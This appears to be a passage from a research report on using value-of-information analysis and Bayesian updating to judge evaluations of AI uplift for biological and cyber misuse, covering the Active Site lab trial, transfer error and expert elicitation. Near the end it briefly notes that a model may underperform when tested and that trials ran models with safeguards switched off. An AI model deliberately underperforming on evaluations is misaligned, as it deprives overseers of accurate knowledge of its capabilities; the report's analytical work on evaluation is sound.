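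Felli and Hazen's example was a published comparison of surgery and radiation for a throat cancer. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, gave an expected 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had varied the inputs and concluded that the choice was sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen gave the inputs probability distributions and found that learning any one of those five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged. Felli and Hazen partly reconstructed the distributions from the published ranges, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the original analysis was a poor guide to research because it missed the most useful input.

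### The same method in engineering

Engineers face a decision with the same structure when they assess an existing building or machine. In the version that Straub and colleagues analyse, the owner can leave the structure alone or pay to strengthen it, which for simplicity removes the risk of failure. Strengthening is worthwhile if

*probability of failure × cost of failure > cost of strengthening*

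Learning one input, such as the load or the strength of a material, changes the estimated probability that a structure will fail. This has value only when the result moves the estimate across the threshold for strengthening the structure, which is the cost of strengthening divided by the cost of failure.

One case that Straub and colleagues studied is the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, a steel tube driven 30 metres into the soil. Failure costs 100 million and has a probability of about 0.04%, so the expected loss is about 37,000. The model's uncertain inputs include how quickly the soil gets stronger with depth and how variable the sideways load is. They estimated the value of learning each input under two different assumptions about the cost of repair.

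| Input | Value if repair costs 10,000 | Value if repair costs 100,000 | Variance-based index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in soil strength with depth | 2.5 | 7,414 | 5% |
| Variability of the sideways load | 1,176 | 6,071 | 70% |

When repair is cheap, the owner should do it, and hardly anything they could learn about the soil would change that. When repair costs ten times as much, the owner should leave the foundation alone unless they get bad news, and learning that the soil is weak would be enough to justify the repair. The value of learning the soil strength therefore rises three-thousandfold, from almost nothing to about the value of learning the load. The estimates vary by around a quarter between simulation runs, which is far too little to explain that rise, but enough to make it uncertain which of the two is worth more to learn at the higher repair cost. The variance-based index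 doesn't take repair costs into account, and it rates the load about fifteen times as important as soil strength whatever the owner is deciding.

Engineers can often test soil and measure loads, and they know roughly what a failed turbine costs. The same reasoning applies to decisions about misuse, but people who study misuse have less reliable inputs.

### Useless results and unwelcome ones

A study can have a high expected value and still be likely to change nothing, because expected value is an average. In *Beyond expected values*, Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) analyse a decision about moving frogs to a new site that might harbour a disease. Testing the site raises the expected population by about 10 frogs. This average combines a 60% chance of gaining about 17 frogs with a 40% chance that the test makes no difference. The researchers recommend also reporting the chance that a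 test makes no difference, for decision-makers who are reluctant to pay for one that may be useless.

The same happens, to a greater degree, with the $20 billion safeguards. Perfect knowledge of uplift is worth $12 billion a year there, even though it leaves the decision unchanged four times out of five. Several evaluations in a row could easily change nothing, but that wouldn't make the testing a waste, just as a year without a fire doesn't make fire insurance a waste.

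In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's assumptions, including that the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about. Misuse can break this assumption because attackers may react to what defenders do or publish, in which case the theorem no longer rules out information doing harm.

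Fixed safety thresholds can also make information unwelcome. Straub and colleagues note that if a regulator limits the probability of failure, an owner whose estimate is just under the limit may prefer not to investigate, because the result could force an expensive repair. AI developers' safety policies also have thresholds. For example, Righetti observes that his AI scenario would meet the $100 billion definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

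Suppose a developer pays for the $2 billion safeguards, bears none of the harm, and has promised to install them only if a test finds uplift. Testing gives it a 50% chance of a $2 billion bill, so a perfect test is worth minus $1 billion to the developer. The same test prevents an expected $18.4 billion of harm to everyone else (own arithmetic). This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to a single decision-maker who bears all the consequences. The conflict between the developer's interest and everyone else's is a reason to have somebody other than the developer decide whether to test.

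### Catastrophic stakes and unreliable probabilities

This arithmetic depends on probabilities invented for the example. A real analysis would have to estimate the probability of the worst level of harm, and the evidence on intent is extremely weak.

Some critics think such numbers should stay out of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that putting a number on speculation can make it look like measurement. They are writing about human extinction, but their doubts about forecasting rare or unique events would also apply to a deliberate epidemic. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, make the deeper objection that analysts can't even list the events that might happen with advanced AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete.

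These objections are good reasons not to treat the output as precise, but weaker reasons not to do the calculation. The government will either require the safeguards or not, and either choice implies a judgement about whether the harm exceeds the cost. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let others check afterwards whose predictions were accurate. This is less useful for events that may never happen, but forecasts about AI progress are easy enough to score.

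Decisions often require much less precision than critics suppose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis to regulators who can't fully quantify a benefit. They work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then judge whether it is plausibly that large. RAND researchers applied this approach to a US counter-terrorism regulation, where the number of attacks prevented was equally hard to know. In the safeguards example, spending $2 billion is worthwhile if the expected harm added by AI exceeds $2.5 billion a year, and the estimate is $23 billion. The safeguards would remain worthwhile until the probability of the highest value for harm per point fell from 20% to about 1.4%, with the difference spread proportionally across the other two values (own arithmetic). People whose estimates of that probability differ by a factor of ten can therefore still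 support the same decision.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives a way to check whether the value of information is equally robust. The analyst calculates it under every probability distribution that the evidence allows, rather than choosing one, and reports the lowest and highest values. A conclusion that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of distribution.

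Suppose the evidence allows anything from 5% to 40% for the highest harm per point. The results below are own arithmetic.

| Cost of safeguards | Value of learning uplift | Value of learning harm per point |
|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $1.0bn throughout | $0.7bn to $1.1bn |
| $20bn | $0.5bn to $13.4bn | $3.4bn to $15.0bn |

At $2 billion, the value of learning uplift doesn't change, because it depends only on the chance that uplift is zero multiplied by the cost of safeguards that would then be pointless. The ranking can change, however, because learning harm per point is worth more when its highest value is unlikely. At $20 billion, learning harm per point is worth more across the whole range, but both amounts vary greatly. They peak at about $13 billion for uplift and $15 billion for harm per point when the probability of that highest value is near 22%, where the decision is closest. Iskandar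 warns that the maximum can lie inside the range like this, so checking only the two ends would miss it.

The probability of zero uplift affects the value of a measurement more than any of these factors. If it were 5% instead of 50%, a perfect measurement of uplift would be worth $0.1 billion instead of $1.0 billion at the lower cost. Anyone who is already sure that a system substantially helps attackers has little reason to pay for a test before requiring cheap safeguards.

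Learning the exact uplift remains valuable even when the worst outcome is so bad that safeguards seem justified whatever a test finds. If safeguards cost $2 billion, making the highest harm per point ten times as large doesn't reduce that value, because zero uplift still means zero added harm. But it lowers the break-even uplift, at which the safeguards' expected benefit equals their cost, from 0.25 points to about 0.03 (own arithmetic). No affordable trial could distinguish 0.03 points from zero, so a better objection than calling the sums meaningless is that very high stakes make real studies less useful.

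Carpenter and colleagues also propose a way to produce numerical estimates. One group would write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise would gradually add events that nobody had imagined before. People have already imagined an epidemic started by a lone attacker, so analysts can at least define what they are estimating. Harms that nobody has thought of would add to the harm per point. Leaving them out could make the $20 billion safeguards look like a bad buy when they aren't, but it can't make the $2 billion safeguards look better than they are.

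## How an evaluation result should change beliefs about uplift

The previous section estimated the value of knowing uplift exactly, but real evaluation results can be wrong. A trial can miss real uplift or, by chance, show uplift that doesn't exist. A result should therefore change beliefs about uplift without making them certain, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

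Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another. Someone who gives 20% to "this system helps attackers" and 80% to "it doesn't" holds odds of 1 to 4. After seeing a result, they should multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other:

*odds after the result = odds before it × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true)*

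Timmerman Report's *The Other Side of Bayes* (2026) uses the usual example of medical screening. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects 99% of cases and correctly gives a negative result to 99% of healthy people. A positive result is 99 times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is healthy, so it raises the odds of illness from 1:999 to 99:999, which is still only a 9% chance. Among 10,000 people, about 10 who are ill and 100 who are healthy would test positive.

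An evaluation result that is equally probable whether or not the model provides uplift has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change beliefs about uplift, however alarming it sounds. An example is a model giving a red team dangerous advice that the team could also have found with a web search.

### A test that makes mistakes

The government in the earlier example is considering safeguards that cost $2 billion a year. It thinks there is a 50% chance that uplift is 0 percentage points, a 30% chance that it is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The safeguards prevent $8 billion of expected harm a year for each point of uplift, so they break even at 0.25 points.

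Suppose a test can come back either "no uplift" or "uplift", and the government's prior probabilities are 50% for zero uplift, 30% for 1 point and 20% for 10 points. The chance of a "no uplift" result is 90% if true uplift is zero, 50% if it is 1 point and 10% if it is 10 points. After a "no uplift" result, the government multiplies each prior by the chance of that result, which gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02, and divides each product by their sum, 0.62. The probability of zero uplift therefore rises from 50% to 0.45/0.62, or 73%. The table and the calculations after it are this report's own arithmetic.

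| True uplift | Before the test | After "no uplift" | After "uplift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 73% | 13% |
| 1 point | 30% | 24% | 39% |
| 10 points | 20% | 3% | 47% |
| Expected uplift | 2.3 points | 0.56 points | 5.1 points |

A "no uplift" result cuts the expected uplift by about three-quarters, to 0.56 points. The safeguards would still prevent about $4.5 billion of harm a year for $2 billion, so the government requires them whichever result the test gives. Because the result can't change the decision, the test's EVSI is zero, even though a perfect measurement would be worth $1.0 billion a year.

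The test would still be worth nothing even if it never missed a 10-point uplift, because the expected uplift after a "no uplift" result would then be exactly 0.25 points, the break-even figure. The problem is that a system with a 1-point uplift passes the test half the time and is dangerous enough to justify cheap safeguards by itself.

Suppose a more accurate test returns "no uplift" with probabilities of 90%, 10% and 1%. After that result, the expected uplift is 0.10 points and the safeguards would prevent $0.83 billion of harm, so the government drops them and gains $1.17 billion on average. The test has a 48% chance of returning this result, so it is worth about $0.56 billion a year.

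If the safeguards cost $20 billion, the cruder test becomes more valuable than the sharper one. The government would then use the safeguards only if a test result justified them. The cruder test is worth $8.0 billion a year and the sharper one $7.6 billion, because the sharper test more often flags systems with 1 point of uplift, which is too little to justify spending $20 billion.

### The Active Site trial

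The best evidence so far on laboratory uplift comes from the trial of 153 novices introduced earlier. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Active Site gave them goals, and they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

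The trial had five tasks, all using harmless materials. Three (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself) formed the core sequence. Before the trial began, Active Site registered success at all three as its main outcome. It counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not completing the sequence.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
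|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, which means no effect. The difference on the main outcome is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

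Several other comparisons favour AI. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of the others. This difference is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests, because attendance came after random assignment and the researchers compared several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons.

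The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent confirmations of uplift, because all the steps involved the same people and nobody could reach a later step in a task without passing the earlier ones.

### Updating on nine successes

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four of 77 with AI and five of 76 without. Suppose an analyst starts with flat priors, meaning that they consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally probable in each group. After *s* successes among *n* people, their belief about the success rate follows a Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1) distribution, whose mean is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That gives 6.3% with AI and 7.7% without. Comparing the two distributions gives a probability for any size of uplift (own arithmetic):

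| Uplift on the core sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 0 points | 36% |
| More than 2 points | 19% |
| More than 5 points | 6% |
| More than 10 points | 0.4% |

So for these participants, models and tasks, an uplift of 10 points is very unlikely, but an uplift of a few points is still quite possible. The same may not be true for real attackers.

A flat prior treats novices as equally likely to succeed 90% of the time as 10%, which hardly anybody believed before the trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions collected before the results were known, with median success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. If an analyst gives those predictions the weight of 20 imagined participants in each group, the best estimate of uplift is about +2 percentage points instead of −1.4, and the probability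 of an uplift above 10 points is between 2% and 3% (own arithmetic). Because the trial had only nine successes, the choice of prior can change whether the best estimate is above or below zero, but a large uplift is improbable under either prior.

A probability like this applies to only one outcome. For cell culture alone, the same calculation with flat priors gives about a 66% chance that uplift exceeds 10 points (own arithmetic). A 10-point uplift can be quite likely for one outcome and nearly ruled out for another, so a report of "a 10-point uplift" is ambiguous unless it names the outcome.

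The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It estimates a skill level for each participant and treats the effects of AI on the tasks as related, so results from cell culture, where successes were common, help estimate the effects on harder tasks. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the probability) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the success rate without AI is the internet group's 6.6%, that ratio implies an uplift of about 2 percentage points, and the top of the interval implies about 9 (own arithmetic).

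The internet group did better on the core sequence in the raw counts, but the model's estimate favours AI because it also draws on results from other tasks. This is reasonable if help with one laboratory task usually means help with another. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and a version that treated the tasks as unrelated predicted the data almost as well. Their priors were "weakly informative", meaning they gave somewhat less weight to extreme values without favouring a particular answer. The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, though the lower end of its range is still consistent with AI making people less successful.

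### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

A significance test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 5%. Here it was 76%, because the AI group did slightly worse and the test was only for improvement.

Five people in the internet group succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant (own calculation, using the trial's test). That is 17%, 10 percentage points more than the internet group. With 12 successes, the AI group would have been 9 points ahead, and the headline result would still have been "no significant difference".

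Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Active Site planned for 90% power. Based on pilot work, it assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people in each group. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the researchers estimated that the trial had 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%, so the trial had roughly a two-in-three chance of missing an effect of that size.

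Statistical power falls when success is rare, because most of the information comes from the successes. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can swing a comparison like this. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Detecting a doubling of the odds with 90% power would take about 440 people in each group, and detecting an effect as small as the pooled estimate of 1.4 would take about 1,800 (own arithmetic).

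The headline also leaves out evidence against uplift. If AI had tripled the odds of success, raising the success rate to about 17%, the trial would have had a 27% chance of a non-significant result, compared with about 95% if AI did nothing. Someone who hears only "not significant" should shift their odds by about 3.5 to 1 against an effect of that size. The actual counts are more informative than the headline. They are about 40 times as probable if AI adds nothing as if it adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, but only about 1.1 times as probable as if it adds 1 point (own arithmetic, with a flat prior for the success rate without AI).

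If the trial measured the uplift that matters in the safeguards example, applying those ratios would lower the government's probability of a 10-point uplift from 20% to less than 1% and raise its probability of a 1-point uplift from 30% to about 34%. Expected uplift would be about 0.4 points and the safeguards would prevent just over $3 billion of harm a year, so the government should still pay $2 billion for them. If they cost more than the harm they would now prevent but less than $18.4 billion, the government should require them before the trial but not after it (own arithmetic).

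The internet group's result is useful by itself. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for the evaluation group METR that it set a baseline for novice ability, which had been a major point of disagreement. With a flat prior, the 90% interval for success without AI runs from about 3% to 13%, so the upper bound is roughly 4 times the lower (own arithmetic). In Righetti's interval for graduates making a more complex virus, the upper bound was 40 times the lower. The trial's baseline can't simply replace his because its tasks were easier, but it will make a later trial that finds 20% success with AI much easier to interpret.

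The main outcome provides almost no evidence about why AI helped so little. Laboratory work may depend on manual skill that nobody can learn from text, or the models may have given bad advice. Both explanations predict few successes, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined better evidence on this, the participants' conversations and notebooks, for one of the core tasks. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group got past a planning step that needed no manual skill. By the new count, only 29 went on to use an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models often gave wrong advice. That supports the second explanation, although people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. Because 2026 models no longer make some of these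 mistakes, the trial's evidence against a large uplift applies to the models of mid-2025 and much less to their successors.

### Carrying an update through a whole risk model

A result about one quantity in a risk model can be evidence about others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to update estimates of those other quantities. A network has a node for each uncertain quantity, with a probability for each of its possible states. An arrow runs from one node to another that it influences, with probabilities for the second node's states given the state of the first. When an analyst enters a result at one node, software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities at the other nodes.

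A network with three nodes is enough to show how a trial result should change beliefs about uplift. The first node is whether an AI system gives good laboratory advice, which has a prior probability of 40%. Arrows run from it to the other two nodes. The second node is the result of a trial with graduates, which finds uplift 80% of the time if the advice is good and 10% of the time if it isn't. The third is whether the system helps people with PhDs, which has a probability of 70% if the advice is good and 5% if it isn't. Before the trial, the chance that PhDs benefit is 31%.

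If the trial finds no uplift, the probability of good advice falls to 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9), or 13%. The chance that PhDs benefit also falls, from 31% to 13%, even though no PhD took part in the trial (own arithmetic with invented numbers). It would have stayed at 31% in a model that treated the two groups' uplift as independent.

Links of this kind matter in Righetti's model, where PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. Suppose the trial's estimated ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence applied to his harder laboratory task. If only graduates benefited, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.17%. If everyone benefited equally, it would rise to 0.21% (own arithmetic, from his central values). The difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumes about people the trial did not test.

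An analyst can also use a network to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the government runs the cruder test from the safeguards example twice and gets "no uplift" both times. If the errors are independent, expected uplift falls to 0.20 points, which is low enough for the government to drop the $2 billion safeguards, and the pair of tests is worth about $0.2 billion a year. If the second test repeats the first one's errors, it adds nothing and expected uplift stays at 0.56 points (own arithmetic). Two evaluations that use the same questions, or the same poorly prompted model, are closer to the second case. The analyst can represent this in the network by giving both results a shared cause.

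Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using benchmarks, red-team results, incident data and expert opinion as evidence for different nodes. They suggest weighting an expert's opinion as if it were a sample of a certain size, like the 20 imagined participants above, so that real data gradually outweigh it. Their example is phishing, with nodes for message realism, targeting, automation and attack volume.

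Evidence varies a lot in how much it reveals about AI. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on personalised phishing messages written by AI, about as many as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. That result would be very surprising if AI were bad at writing such messages. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but they could have grown that much without AI, so the likelihood ratio for that increase is much closer to 1.

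Building a network requires many probabilities, and for AI misuse most of them would be expert guesses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce and that there is not yet an objective dataset of intolerable outcomes to check a network against. They also warn that people must keep revising a network's structure as well as its probabilities. An evaluation result changes only the estimates that the network's arrows connect it to. If no arrow runs from capability to the number of attempts, even a large measured uplift leaves the estimate of attempts unchanged. Adding that arrow would mean guessing how strongly capability affects attackers' behaviour.

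## How well test results carry over to real attackers, and for how long

Researchers can't run uplift trials on real attackers, so they recruit volunteers, who have different motives, work on harmless tasks, and often use AI models that developers have replaced by the time the results come out. Transfer error is the gap between the uplift measured in a study and the uplift for real attackers. The results of the Active Site trial make an uplift above 10 percentage points very unlikely for its own participants, models and tasks. The larger the transfer error might be, the less this should reassure a government.

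### Why a larger trial stops helping

Suppose an analyst has no idea whether a study overstates or understates real uplift, but can say roughly how large the gap might be. If the gap has nothing to do with which volunteers happened to take part, the variances of the two errors add:

*remaining variance about real-world uplift = transfer variance + sampling variance / n*

Transfer variance is the variance of the transfer error. Sampling variance is the variance of the difference between one randomly chosen person with AI and one without it, and *n* is the number of people in each group. The formula assumes that the analyst had only vague beliefs about uplift before the study. Recruiting more people shrinks the sampling term but not the transfer term.

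At the success rates in the Active Site trial, the sampling variance is about 1,100 squared percentage points divided by the number of people in each group. With 76 people per group, the sampling error therefore has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Nobody has measured the transfer error, so the table uses an assumed standard deviation of 5 points for it. The figures in the table and the next two paragraphs are this report's own calculations.

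| People in each group | Sampling error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 152 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 760 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 |

Ten times as many participants would cut the total error by less than a fifth. A second trial of the original size would cut it more if it used different kinds of people and tasks, so that its transfer error was equally large but independent of the first trial's. Averaging the two trials would reduce the error to 4.4 points, which is lower than the first trial could reach with unlimited participants. Averaging two such trials is better than adding any number of participants to one whenever a trial's sampling error is smaller than its transfer error, which here means when it has more than about 44 people in each group.

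Two trials are unlikely to have fully independent transfer errors, because both would use volunteers who know their work is harmless. If the trials share half of their transfer variance, the average of their results has an error of 5.1 points, about the same as if the first trial had been ten times larger.

Righetti, in his lessons from the trial for METR, writes that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real effects, so analysts can't correct for the error. Trial results depend on people's skill at using a model as well as on what the model can do. In this trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them work out why an experiment was failing. A determined attacker would have longer to learn, and other people might build tools that make the same model more useful. On the other hand, Active Site switched off the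 filters that most attackers would have to get around.

### How large the gap can be

The clearest evidence of large transfer errors comes from comparing studies that used the same generation of models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. AI access multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). In the laboratory trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it on the core sequence, and the pooled estimate for a typical task was 1.42 times. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Predicting laboratory uplift from the computer-based result would have overestimated it by a factor of three to five (own arithmetic).

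The gain from AI also varied widely between the computer-based tasks. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. On a long virology design task, they scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers suspect the design task showed no gain because they had given everyone the published paper describing the method, so people without AI did not have to find it. Measured uplift can therefore depend heavily on the comparison group's resources, and a real attacker may have more or fewer.

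Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. A benchmark score would have been a poor guide to what these novices could achieve, though it might be a better guide for people with more practice using AI.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how a benchmark result translates into successful attacks. The benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to build and install working malware after tricking its way into a large company's systems. Forecasters in an earlier study had put that chance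 at 25% without AI.

The researchers chose five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, wrote down a probability, discussed it within one of two groups, and revised it. The table shows the average final estimates of the five people who answered for every puzzle, three in group A and two in group B. These averages were calculated for this report from their individual answers.

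| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For an AI system that could solve the hardest puzzle, group A estimated the uplift at 47 points and group B at 13. The exercise specified exactly what the system could do, so the whole difference comes from their disagreement about how well test results carry over to real attackers.

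Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition puzzles are isolated, while a real operation involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Because discussion brought the views within each group closer together, the table is better read as two arguments than as five independent judgements. Murray and colleagues conclude that adding more such puzzles would not resolve the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

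The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 157 people three practice attacks, each a chain of steps, and let half the participants use leading AI models. Nearly everybody failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices gained most on the first few steps, which the researchers interpret as a sign that AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to carry on.

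These results are closer to what group B expected. But they are weak evidence against group A, because a task that almost nobody completes provides little information about how AI would help people who are close to completing it.

Safeguards are another reason test results may not carry over to real attackers. Half of the people with AI in the cyber trial had a model refuse at least one request, but about 90% of the AI users in the computer-based biology study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Developers also sell the same model in different forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A trial of the model without safeguards would measure how much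 it could help an attacker who defeated them, which could be much more than the public version helps with its safeguards intact.

### Novices or experts

Most of the large uplift trials have recruited novices, who are easier to find than experts and easier to divide into comparable groups. The argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million were willing to carry out an attack, a country of 300 million people would have 300 potential attackers. If 200,000 of those people had doctorates in biology, the expected number of potential attackers among them would be 0.2.

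The argument for testing experts is that they are much closer to succeeding. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior biodefence researcher. Trained people may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, and they are better at noticing when a model is wrong. AI would probably give them dangerous help earlier than it would novices, so a government that waits for a trial to show that AI helps novices could learn of the danger too late.

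The table uses Righetti's central values to compare the two arguments. It shows how many extra attempts per thousand years would come from people able to carry them out if AI raised one group's laboratory success and nothing else changed (own arithmetic).

| Group | Success rises by 1 percentage point | Success rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Graduates | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Everybody else | 5.2 | 0.5 |

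The least trained group matters most if AI adds the same number of percentage points to everybody's chances of success, but PhDs matter most if it multiplies everybody's chances by the same factor. Equal percentage-point gains are hard to believe when the groups start this far apart, because one point would multiply the chances of people who start at 0.1% by eleven. But AI may well multiply a graduate's chances by more than a PhD's, because PhDs have less left to learn. Righetti's AI scenario assumes this larger multiplier for graduates.

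It is unclear from the data which pattern is right. In the cyber trial, the novices gained more points than the technical participants, who were not experts. In an early OpenAI trial with GPT-4, which involved planning but no laboratory work, 50 people with doctorates improved their accuracy by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and 50 students by 0.25. Neither comparison is statistically reliable.

Experts differ so much that a trial needs either many of them or a design that accounts for their differences. For example, each expert could do one task with AI and a matched task without it, so that each person is compared with themselves. METR adds that success is harder to define when experts work on something new than when novices follow an established procedure. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory.

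The current evidence on experts comes mostly from planning exercises in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people writing virology protocols made an average of 4.3 critical errors with that model, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. None of them produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, so either the newer model was less helpful or chance can produce differences of this size. In a separate exercise on planning a biological catastrophe, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the AI's help and likely to succeed.

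For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees with the second conclusion but points out that it depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Sampling error is still large with so few experts, so recruiting more of them would help in a way that recruiting more novices to the laboratory trial would not. Test results also understate a model's abilities if testers fail to draw out its best performance (weak elicitation) or if the model underperforms when tested. The reviewers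 suspect weak elicitation in one automated test of Mythos 5.1, where they estimate that the human experts had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

### How quickly results go out of date

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, roughly indicates how much the wrong advice from mid-2025 models mattered in one task of the Active Site trial. To assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and the right method of joining them. Many of the participants Active Site had counted as choosing correctly had requested several pieces, including the right ones.

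Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks for the pieces people used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another 4 the wrong method. Of the rest, 41% succeeded at the hands-on part. The original count had implied a success rate of only 21%, which made manual skill look like a much bigger obstacle.

If all 60 had planned correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, 32% of the whole AI group would have assembled the DNA instead of 16%. The AI group would have led the internet group on this task by about 14 points instead of trailing by about 3 (own arithmetic). This is probably an overestimate, since some of the people who planned badly would also have struggled with the lab work, but it is still a large change from correcting one kind of advice.

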